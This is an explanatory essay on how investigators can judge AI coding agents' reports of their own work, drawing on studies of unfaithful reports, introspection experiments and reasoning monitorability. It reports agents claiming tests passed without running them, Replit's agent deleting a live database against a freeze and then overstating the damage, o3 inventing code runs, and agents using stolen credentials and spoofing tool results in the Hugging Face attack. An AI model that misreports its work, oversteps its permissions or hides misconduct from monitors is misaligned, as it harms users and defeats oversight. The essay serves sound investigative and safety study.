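Agents often state a plan before they act, and a report could describe the plan when it ought to describe the work. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps, logged actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence also appeared, in the same order, in the plan *P* and in the log *L*:

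$$C(R,X)=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|},\qquad \text{Rep}=C(R,P)-C(R,L)$$

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file twice, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, so *C(R,P)* is 1. Only the edit is in the log, so *C(R,L)* is 0.5 and the index is 0.5. A positive index means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

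Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally lean towards the plan. They did lean towards it when the agent had departed from the plan, and the further the work strayed, the closer the report came to the plan (rank correlation 0.55). When the agent carried out every planned step in order, reports were usually closer to the log.

Part of that correlation could come from sorting errors in the index. If the agent in the example had run the tests through an unusual tool that the sorting rules put under "other", the log would seem to lack a test run, and the agent would appear to have departed from its plan and reported the plan in place of the work, although its report was accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after allowing for the lengths of the three sequences, but that wouldn't remove sorting errors.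 The finding still suggests looking for steps that the agent planned and reported but never took, which are easy to find once the plan and the log are side by side. Agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their planned steps on average.

### Why there is no good rate of false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich declined to say how often agents' claims are false because their model judge turned out to be too generous. They hand-coded 99 claims it had already judged, without seeing its verdicts. The judge had found support in the log for 66 of the claims, and the hand coding found support for 36. In 37 cases the judge found support and the hand coding didn't, while the reverse happened 7 times. Agreement was not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

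The judge's verdicts implied that 35.3 per cent of all claims were unsupported, and because the judge was lenient, the true figure is probably higher. The hand coding can't be used to estimate it, because the 99 claims came only from those the fixed rules couldn't settle, and the sample was chosen to cover each kind of verdict. The 64 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to agents' claims as a whole.

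The content of the unsupported claims is more informative than their number. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the remote server, but the log ended with commands that only display changes. Neither claim has to be false, since the tests might well have passed. An investigator with a saved copy of the code can run the tests to check, but the result wouldn't show whether the agent had any grounds for its report.

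Studies also disagree about what "unsupported" means. *AgentSWE* (2026) counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it, so "everything is working" in the ten-action example would not count. In one of its cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run. The test in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) likewise requires an agent's statement that it has verified its code to be backed by a relevant check run after the code last changed.

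By that test, unsupported statements were fairly rare. *Knowing When to Stop* found them in 22 of 510 complete runs (about 4 per cent) under one set-up and 32 of 510 (about 6 per cent) under another. These figures are rough because the reviewer was an AI assistant with access to the overall results, but they are still good evidence that coding agents usually have some basis for saying they have checked their work.

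A claim can have some basis in the log and still be wrong about the outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had created the branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update followed a different branch in the contributor's own copy. The log would confirm every step the agent took, even though the pull request had not been updated.

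Developers notice some of these errors themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 such episodes found, 22.58 per cent involved an inaccurate report, typically a claim that unfinished or untested work was complete. This percentage is a share of objections, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are inaccurate. The data also omit false reports that developers didn't notice or worked around without objecting. More than a quarter of the sessions come from the same collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

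The share of episodes with inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of complaints fell. When Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and agents in command-line tools separately, the rise was no longer statistically significant in either group. The growing use of command-line agents may therefore partly explain it. Across the whole dataset, inaccurate reports occurred in 26.66 per cent of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36 per cent of episodes with agents in code editors.

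Tang and colleagues' model judge had the opposite problem and was too quick to find fault on its first pass. It sometimes objected to conduct that hadn't bothered the developer, or blamed an agent because a file or tool call was missing from the log. A second pass removed 46 per cent of the episodes. A company that uses a model to compare a report with a log should check a sample by hand, because the model can err in either direction and a gap in the log can look like the agent's fault. Requiring the model to cite the log entry behind each verdict also helps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, so that a person can follow the links.

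Even a correct comparison often doesn't show why the system's account is wrong. Tang and colleagues' judge couldn't determine from the conversation why the agent had made the error in nearly half of the inaccurate reports.

### Replit's agent

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted when questioned that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when its queries came back empty, violated explicit instructions and "destroyed months of work in seconds".

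These admissions need different evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so that part doesn't rest on the agent's word. Whether it knowingly broke the freeze depends on whether the instruction was in its context when it issued the command. Tom's Hardware also quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking", which is the hardest claim to check because no entry in a tool-call log could confirm it. A log could show whether the queries really came back empty. If they did, the agent may have believed there were no data to lose, and the deletion would look more like a mistake, although it would still have broken the freeze.

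Lemkin's questions to the agent were not neutral. He asked it to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it gave itself 95. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* criticizes him for pressing the agent so hard, even asking it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. Asking for a confession in that way will probably produce one, and its tone is very weak evidence about the deletion.

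The agent's most damaging false claims were that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes both claims from Lemkin's post of 19 July. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the available options. Replit's documentation makes the second explanation more plausible. As The Stack points out, the documentation described a rollback as reversing "any database changes". But it also described a rollback as affecting the "development environment", the copy in which programmers try things out, and the agent had deleted a live database. Companies usually keep development and live databases apart, and Replit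 began separating them automatically only after this incident. An agent that knew the usual practice, or had read the documentation too literally, could have sincerely concluded that a rollback wouldn't help.

That doesn't explain the agent's claim to have destroyed every version, which is about its own actions. The rollback succeeded, so at least one usable version had survived. The agent had therefore confessed to more than it had done, and an investigator who trusts confessions because they count against the speaker would have been misled.

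### Invented actions and invented offences

In other cases, the action never took place. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Transluce, a lab that studies AI systems, describes tests of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it tended to defend them with more invented details. An investigator can reject the laptop story without a log by checking which tools the model had.

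Transluce suggested several causes. One was training that rewards correct answers but does little to encourage a model to admit what it can't do. Another was that OpenAI's system discarded the model's reasoning after each turn. When a user asked how the model had reached its last answer, the model could no longer read that reasoning and may have made up a plausible story. This could explain invented accounts of earlier answers, but not a claim in the very first answer to have run code, because the model still had its reasoning then. Some newer set-ups avoid this problem. Codex, for example, sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request.

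In one post, AI Weirdness got ChatGPT to apologise for advice about giraffes and radishes that it had never given, and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. These apologies show that a chatbot can accept a false accusation as easily as it makes a false claim. ChatGPT gave a reason for its supposed radish error that a gardener might well have believed, and it listed steps it was already taking to deal with the dinosaurs, though it was taking none. The amount of detail in an account is therefore a poor guide to its truth. A confession is evidence of a mistake only to the extent that the system would have been less likely to confess if it had done nothing wrong.

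Asking the system to confirm its own account doesn't help much either. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a court brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and that legal databases contained them. Searching those databases would have been a better check. Sarkar argues that a model's explanation of its output is just more output, produced without special access to how the first output came about. Whether models have some limited access is a question for experiments on introspection.

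### Omission, confabulation and lying

A false statement in an agent's report may be a lie, but there are at least two other explanations. The agent may have had bad information, for instance because a tool reported that a backup had succeeded when it had failed. Or it may have confabulated, giving a plausible account of its conduct without access to what happened and without meaning to deceive. Researchers at Anthropic treat a model as lying when it generates statements that it believes to be false. A report with no false statements can also be deceptive, if the agent left something out so that the reader would believe something false.

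An agent may know more or less when it writes its report than it did when it acted. An agent that deleted a database by mistake can lie about it later, and one that deleted it knowingly can give a false account in good faith if compaction has since removed the deletion from its context. So the investigator needs the last text that the harness sent to the model before the model wrote the report. If the error message from a failed backup was no longer in that text, and no file the agent had read mentioned it, the agent probably wasn't lying when it reported a success. If the message was there, the agent may have been lying or may have overlooked it.

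Changing what the agent is told can help to distinguish confabulation from deliberate concealment. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed without clearly signalling it. In 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the instructions, the agent stated a value that the tool hadn't returned or invented a reason for withholding one. When the tool's response plainly stated that it had failed, agents reported the failure honestly. An agent set on hiding failures would have had just as much reason to hide these, so most of the inventions look like confabulation. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, also found that the rate of fabricated details ranged from 0.8 to 28.3 per cent across the reporting policies they compared.

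The most direct evidence of a lie is reasoning text in which the model states the truth, or a plan to mislead, just before it says something else. Halstead and Westover describe such cases in o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, which they gave tasks it couldn't do. They note that when a model writes no reasoning, it can be unclear whether a false claim of success is a hallucination, an attempt to please or a deliberate deception. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that explicit statements of intent are rare and that self-serving falsehoods without stated intent are more common. The lack of such a statement doesn't show that an agent made an honest mistake, because reasoning text can leave out what drove the model.

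Whether a falsehood benefits the agent is weaker evidence. If all of an agent's errors make its work look better, that is suspicious, but training that rewards reports of success could produce the same pattern in a model that believes what it reports. Replit's agent falsely said it had destroyed every version of the database, which made its conduct look worse than it was. That makes a lie less likely, though a person who wanted to prevent further investigation might say the same thing.

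In the ten-action example, the agent denied touching the web server two actions after restarting it. The run was short, so the restart was almost certainly still in its context. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the engineer would be annoyed about the restart and didn't need to hear of it, the denial was a lie. But if the command named only `svc_12`, and nothing in the agent's context showed that `svc_12` was the web server, the agent had no way of knowing that its denial was false.

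## Asking a restarted system to diagnose its own error

Suppose the engineer in the invented case restarts the agent from the surviving log and asks what went wrong. The agent says it assumed that every database with no recent log-ins was a test copy. Even if this is true, the engineer still needs to know how the agent arrived at that answer, because that determines how far she can trust its next one, which she may have no way to check.

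The agent could have reached the right diagnosis in three ways. It could have read the log, seen that the earlier run looked up only log-ins before it began deleting, and drawn the conclusion any careful reader could draw. It could have had special access to its own workings, for instance through the internal states it rebuilt from the restored text. Or it could have repeated a stock explanation that happened to fit. Mistaking a live database for a test copy is a common accident, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of such accidents might suggest it whatever had happened.

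The answer reads the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs comparisons. She can give the same log to a different model, which has no access to the agent's internal workings. If that model gives the same explanation, she has no reason to think the agent did more than read the log. To test whether the agent is just offering a common explanation, she can ask it about other incidents whose causes she already knows. Suppose it blames the log-in check in 80 per cent of the incidents the check caused and in 60 per cent of those it didn't. If she initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the check caused the current error, the agent's answer should raise her estimate only to about 57 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

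Special access to its own internal states would make an agent's testimony much more valuable, because the agent could provide information missing from the log. Researchers have been testing for such access since 2024, mostly by asking models about their tendencies or their state when questioned. An investigator wants to know about one past act, so each result applies only indirectly.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

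Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. In one comparison, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 31.8 per cent. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

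But GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, and a model may predict itself well merely because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) used a stricter comparison. It asked models about grammar and about which word comes next, because researchers can directly measure how probable a model finds a sentence. It then checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Across 21 open models, it found no sign that a model had special access to itself.

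Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reconciles the two results by suggesting that a model predicts itself well because it uses the same learned concepts for the prediction as for the behaviour, so it would not need to observe itself. Similarly, a person asked whether they would like a certain joke can imagine hearing it and see whether they laugh.

One advantage of self-prediction for the engineer is that it doesn't depend on the log, because a model's tendencies are in its weights, which survive the restart. The agent might correctly report that it tends to treat idle databases as test copies, even if it has no memory of 2.30 that afternoon. That tendency is relevant to the error but doesn't establish what the agent did then.

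A model may be unable to describe even a strong tendency of its own. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, so one might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and hardly at all about its price. The training examples contained only the choices, not the preferences. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model how much weight each character gave to each feature. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work out the answers from common sense.

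Partway through training, the model's choices followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. In two of them, descriptions and choices were negatively correlated. A model can therefore act on a consistent rule and misreport it without intending to mislead.

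Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise accurate reports without checking them against behaviour. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, they measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which for describing. The two patterns were more alike in the models with accurate descriptions (average similarity 0.34, against 0.08 in the others). A developer with access to the weights might one day use such a test to decide which of a system's statements about itself to believe. So far it works only on preferences that the researchers themselves put into the models.

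### Planted concepts and disowned words

A researcher can test a model's report about an internal state only by knowing what that state is, so Lindsey put a known one into the model. He recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text) for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it was processing something else. He had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and he asked whether it noticed one.

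Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It also had to report the concept before writing anything related to it, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. Lindsey warns that the model still failed in most trials and that it may have invented the details it added, such as how the thought felt.

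In that experiment, the concept was still being added while the model answered. Another of Lindsey's tests comes much closer to asking about a past act. The experimenter showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, models usually said it was an accident.

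Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 denied intending the word less often, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the word, didn't have the same effect. The model was evidently comparing the word with something in its earlier state. This is good evidence that a model's answer about a past output can draw on more than the visible text.

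A complete restart rebuilds the states that preceded a command, so asking "Did you mean to write `live_14`?" has some value. But the experiment also shows that the answer can be misleading. With the concept planted, the model said it had meant to write a word that it had not written, and gave a reason that it had never had. It seems to check whether it was likely to produce the word. If the software had randomly picked `live_14` when the model gave it a 2 per cent chance, the restarted agent might well say it hadn't meant to write the command. It might say the same about a command that somebody had edited into the log. And it might accept a command that another program had issued, if the command suited its plans.

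A restarted agent's answer helps most when the investigator already knows that the agent issued the command and wants to distinguish a slip from a planning mistake. An agent that had planned to delete `test_14` should find `live_14` in the command surprising, while one that had decided to delete every idle database shouldn't. Neither answer would show whether the agent knew the database was live.

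*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that models run this check only when someone asks, just before answering. The model needs its earlier states to make the comparison at that point, because it doesn't store a judgment of each output. If the harness compacts the context between the command and the question, or the engineer restores only part of the text, the model has much less to compare the command with.

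The same models also respond differently to their own writing even when they aren't asked who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about what came next when reading its own answer. This automatic recognition works through a different mechanism from the one models use to say whether they wrote something, so a model's statement that it did or didn't write a text doesn't directly report whether it automatically recognized that text.

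### Noticing that something is unusual

Researchers can easily mistake a model's ordinary reading of a text for special access to its own internal states. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations, which looked like introspection. The labels came from a probe trained to separate wrongdoing from innocent conduct in sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) shuffled the probe's training labels, so that the labels it produced still came from the activations but no longer had anything to do with what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label, because they had been sorting the sentences by meaning.

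Lindsey's injection test avoids this problem, because the text is the same whether or not a concept is planted. Singh and colleagues accept that, but they question what the model detects. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic. When the only choices were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third choice, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference, so the models may have been noticing only that something was odd.

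In the case of the deleted database, suppose the restarted agent says that its processing felt unusual shortly before the deletion. The log it has just read has no entries between 2.10 and 2.50 and ends with the customer data gone, which is odd enough to explain the remark. The agent could be responding to the gap in the log while sincerely describing it as something that happened to it.

A further limit is that a model may detect that a concept was injected without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At its most sensitive layer, Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers, but its best rate for naming the right concept, at a different layer, was 13.9 per cent. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected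 concepts, and 3,542 of the 4,733 were "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model detects a disturbance and then fills in the content with whatever is most readily available. Psychologists have similarly proposed that people may sense that something affected their judgement and then pick a plausible cause. In another of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's own side of the conversation contained the planted word. This raised the rate of correct naming much more than the rate of detection, as one would expect if the model searches the visible text for its answer.

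An agent that says "I misread the label" after a database accident might have a real signal that its command was out of place, but attach the most familiar cause to it. The engineer would find the explanation convincing because the agent was right that the command was out of place.

*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers removed the planted concept before asking about it, but a smaller Qwen model could still often pick the right concept from a list of nine. It was almost always right about "programming" and never right about "cats" or "bread". Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept unprompted, and Lederman and Mahowald suspect that planting a concept just makes the model more likely to output its name. Even so, something specific about the earlier state had survived in the cache.

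*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result so far. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. For comparison, he asked the same questions in sham runs with no alteration. Given one altered and one sham run, the models' answers would have identified the altered one 50.07 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the two models he examined most closely, a probe could detect the alteration from the activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained information about the alteration that the models' answers didn't convey.

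One of the models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident when something had been altered. Someone going by its confidence would have identified the altered run about 65 per cent of the time. This signal is weak and can only be used by comparing many sessions, but it suggests asking how sure a system is as well as what it thinks.

Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because models of 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters beat chance in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the models where it was. The models named the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The task favoured the models, because the question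 offered a fixed set of places and the researchers had kept only the concepts that the models located best.

Zou and colleagues also traced how each model produces its answer. A small group of attention heads, the parallel units that draw in information from earlier text, influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the location. By replacing the first group's output, the researchers could make the model answer "none" even when the later heads still had the location. A restarted agent that reports nothing unusual may therefore hold contrary information that doesn't reach its answer.

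Locating a planted change may also be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the internal processing of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published weights from many stages of training. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of that training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. But a probe did better than chance even on a network with random, untrained weights, so the alteration can be detected without any understanding. When the researchers made the alteration a few layers later, the finished model's accuracy dropped to 37.7 per cent.

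Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the full sense requires a state that represents another state, as some computer programs can inspect descriptions of their own variables. An alarm that goes off when a number gets too large would detect tampering reliably but wouldn't qualify. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change can already be introspection. An investigator could use the alarm whether or not it counts as introspection, as long as it responded to the right thing. But nobody has yet shown a model reliably reporting the kind of state she cares about, such as an ordinary belief, formed without outside interference, that a database was a test copy.

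### Finding the error in the record

For now, a restarted agent is mainly useful for reading the records, because it already knows the task and can get through a thousand pages in minutes. It can do this without any special access to its earlier reasoning, but it has to read them well.

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well models find errors in agents' logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The model had to name the agent responsible and the decisive error, roughly the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success. The best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. *TRAIL*, by Deshpande and colleagues, used 148 long logs in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored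 11 per cent.

Models have improved enormously since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current one would do. The definition of a decisive error is still useful, and it shows why even a perfect score wouldn't settle the engineer's question. In the invented case, the decisive error might be the agent's decision at 2.05 to look only at log-ins, but the engineer wants to know whether the agent knew at 2.30 that the database was live. The agent could have made an innocent decision at 2.05, seen a customer's name in the database at 2.25, and carried on.

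In the more recent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

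The analysts also tended to interpret events as the agents in the transcripts had. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

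The analyst may have been lenient because each transcript contained page after page of an agent justifying its actions, and the analyst accepted the justification. If so, a model from another company might do the same. Favouritism towards its own model is a weaker explanation, because only a few of the attackers were also Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts were lying, though they doubt they would have caught it. Changing the instructions improved the work somewhat, and they think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

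*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides separate evidence that models favour their own work. Models compared summaries of news articles and rated their own more highly than people did. When training made a model better at recognising its own writing, its preference for that writing also grew. Favouring a summary it wrote is very different from excusing a deletion it made, but this is still a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of a run by the same model.

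A model may judge an agent too leniently when it reads a transcript, yet wrongly blame itself when an upset person asks what it has done. ChatGPT and Replit's agent have both made false confessions in conversation. The engineer therefore has to find out how this model behaves with this record instead of correcting for a fixed amount of leniency.

### How to question the system

The investigator should first save the restored text and start every session from a copy of it. An agent's answers become part of its context, so once it has said "I assumed it was a test copy", its later answers in the same conversation will probably agree with that. If she asks twenty questions, each in a fresh session, she can see whether the agent gives the same explanation without having its earlier answers in context.

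She should also present the record in two ways. In half of the sessions, the agent continues from the restored text as its own history. In the other half, a new session of the same model receives the log as a document about an unnamed agent. If the model is much harder or easier on the agent when the history is presented as its own, the difference could come from bias on this case. It could also come from special access, because only the sessions that continue the history can draw on any earlier states in the ordinary way. She needs to compare the answers with facts to tell which.

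The wording of the question can affect the answer more than what the model knows. In *Latent Introspection*, accuracy ranged from 50.1 to 84 per cent depending on how the prompt described what the researchers had done and which background document came with it. The model did worst with an accurate description and no document, and best with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", preceded by meaningless filler text. One poetic document made the model about 47 per cent likely to say "yes" when nobody had planted a concept. A document explaining how introspection might work improved one model's accuracy but lowered another's to below chance.

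Any wording of a question will affect the agent's reply, but the engineer can still avoid supplying the answer. She can ask "What happened between 2.10 and 2.50?" instead of "Why did you delete the customer database?", which implies that the agent deleted it. She should say that "the log doesn't show" is an acceptable reply, and she should try several versions of each question. If the explanation changes from one version to another, it's probably a response to the wording.

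Ferrara's sham runs suggest another safeguard. The engineer can ask the agent the same questions about an afternoon when it worked normally and nothing went missing. If the agent reports a mistake in 12 of 20 sessions about the normal afternoon and in 14 of 20 about the one under investigation, its confession is very weak evidence of a mistake.

Repeating a question also lets her estimate how often the agent gives a particular answer, with a margin of error. Fourteen log-in explanations in 20 sessions suggest that the agent would give that explanation between 46 and 88 per cent of the time. This rate measures how consistent the agent is, not whether it is right, as Qwen's thousands of apples show.

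Next she should give the same log and questions to a model from another developer. If that model also names the log-in check as the cause in 13 sessions out of 20, other readers can reach that explanation from the log, and she can look for the lines that support it. If it does so in only 3, that doesn't show that the original agent has extra information about the error, because the two models may interpret the same log differently. The same objection applied to comparing Llama with GPT-4o. A closely related version of the original model is a better comparison, if the provider still offers one.

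Most of her questions should have answers that she can check:

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which line in the log first identifies the database as live? | Find the line and see what it says |
| Which databases did the agent look up before 2.10? | Compare with the database host's log |
| If the clean-up script had deleted the data, where would it have left a trace? | Look there |
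| What did the agent do at 2.20? | The log is blank, so the correct answer is that it doesn't show |

The first three are requests for help with reading, and a good answer is useful whatever its source. The last tests the agent's reliability as a witness, because a restarted agent that describes what it did at 2.20 is guessing.

The engineer can strengthen this test by withholding a fact she already knows. Suppose the host's records show that the delete command came from the server that runs the clean-up script. She leaves this out of the restored text and asks the agent which machine sent the command. If the agent names its own machine and describes typing the command there, it has invented a detail, and she should give no weight to the parts of its account that she can't check.

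## Evidence of knowledge in reasoning text and internal activations

A restarted agent that invents a story about typing the delete command is unreliable, but the original agent may have left better evidence. Suppose the engineer finds the full request that the harness sent at 2.51, containing this reasoning text from 2.29: "live_14 looks like the customer database, but deleting it frees the most space." The engineer would learn more from that line than from anything the agent says the next day.

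### Words written before the act

When the agent wrote its reasoning at 2.29, nobody had told it that the data were gone or asked it to explain itself, so neither the outcome nor a question could have shaped what it wrote. Boonen's email to Quoine, by contrast, was weak evidence because he wrote it after seeing the trades. A model also reads its own reasoning text when it writes the next command, so a remark about the customer database at 2.29 could have influenced the command at 2.30.

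But the agent may have raised the possibility in that line and dismissed it a sentence later, so the engineer has to read on to the command. The line may also not have influenced what the agent did next, and it doesn't show whether the agent thought it had permission.

In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search between 10 and 30 transcripts, drawn at random from the roughly 285 they had at the time, for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they understood this. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. The search found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

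A few agents acted on what they had recognised. One judged the uploads to Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another found a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but did not do so on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. In these cases, at least, the agents' recognition could guide their conduct, which is part of acting knowingly.

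The same agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, a secret string that proves a successful break-in. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting flags they had worked out within hours. This false belief led to the attack, but the agents who wrote that the attack was out of scope still knew that it was.

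It is less certain how many of the roughly 700 attackers knew. If the classifiers read 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was intended, the true share of such agents could still be as high as 10 per cent, or about 70 agents, with 95 per cent confidence. If they read only 10, it could be as high as 26 per cent. The transcripts also came from OpenAI's first, selective set, and some had gaps. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was lenient towards the agents it read about. This makes the result slightly more convincing, because a lenient classifier would have readily reported an agent that thought it had permission.

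OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty passages of reasoning word for word. They had to paraphrase the rest, sometimes without being sure what the agent had meant. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. An agent could know that the user had authorised only one server and still think that the group's agreement mattered.

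Agents could have written their reasoning for show. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although many had worked hard on faking their tool calls. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. The tool-call log alone would not have explained this result. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents didn't fake their reasoning too, but they raise the possibility that OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, so the agents never learned to worry about who might read it.

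### When the reasoning leaves out what mattered

Reasoning text can sound sincere and still omit what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions that they had biased, for instance by making "A" the right answer in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. The bias reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned it and instead wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

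Those models reasoned in writing only because they were prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They added a hint to a question and, when the hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The hint an investigator would most want to hear about presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned using that hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

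Both models are old now, but the reasoning text of newer ones doesn't necessarily reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well its reasoning text reveals misconduct, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

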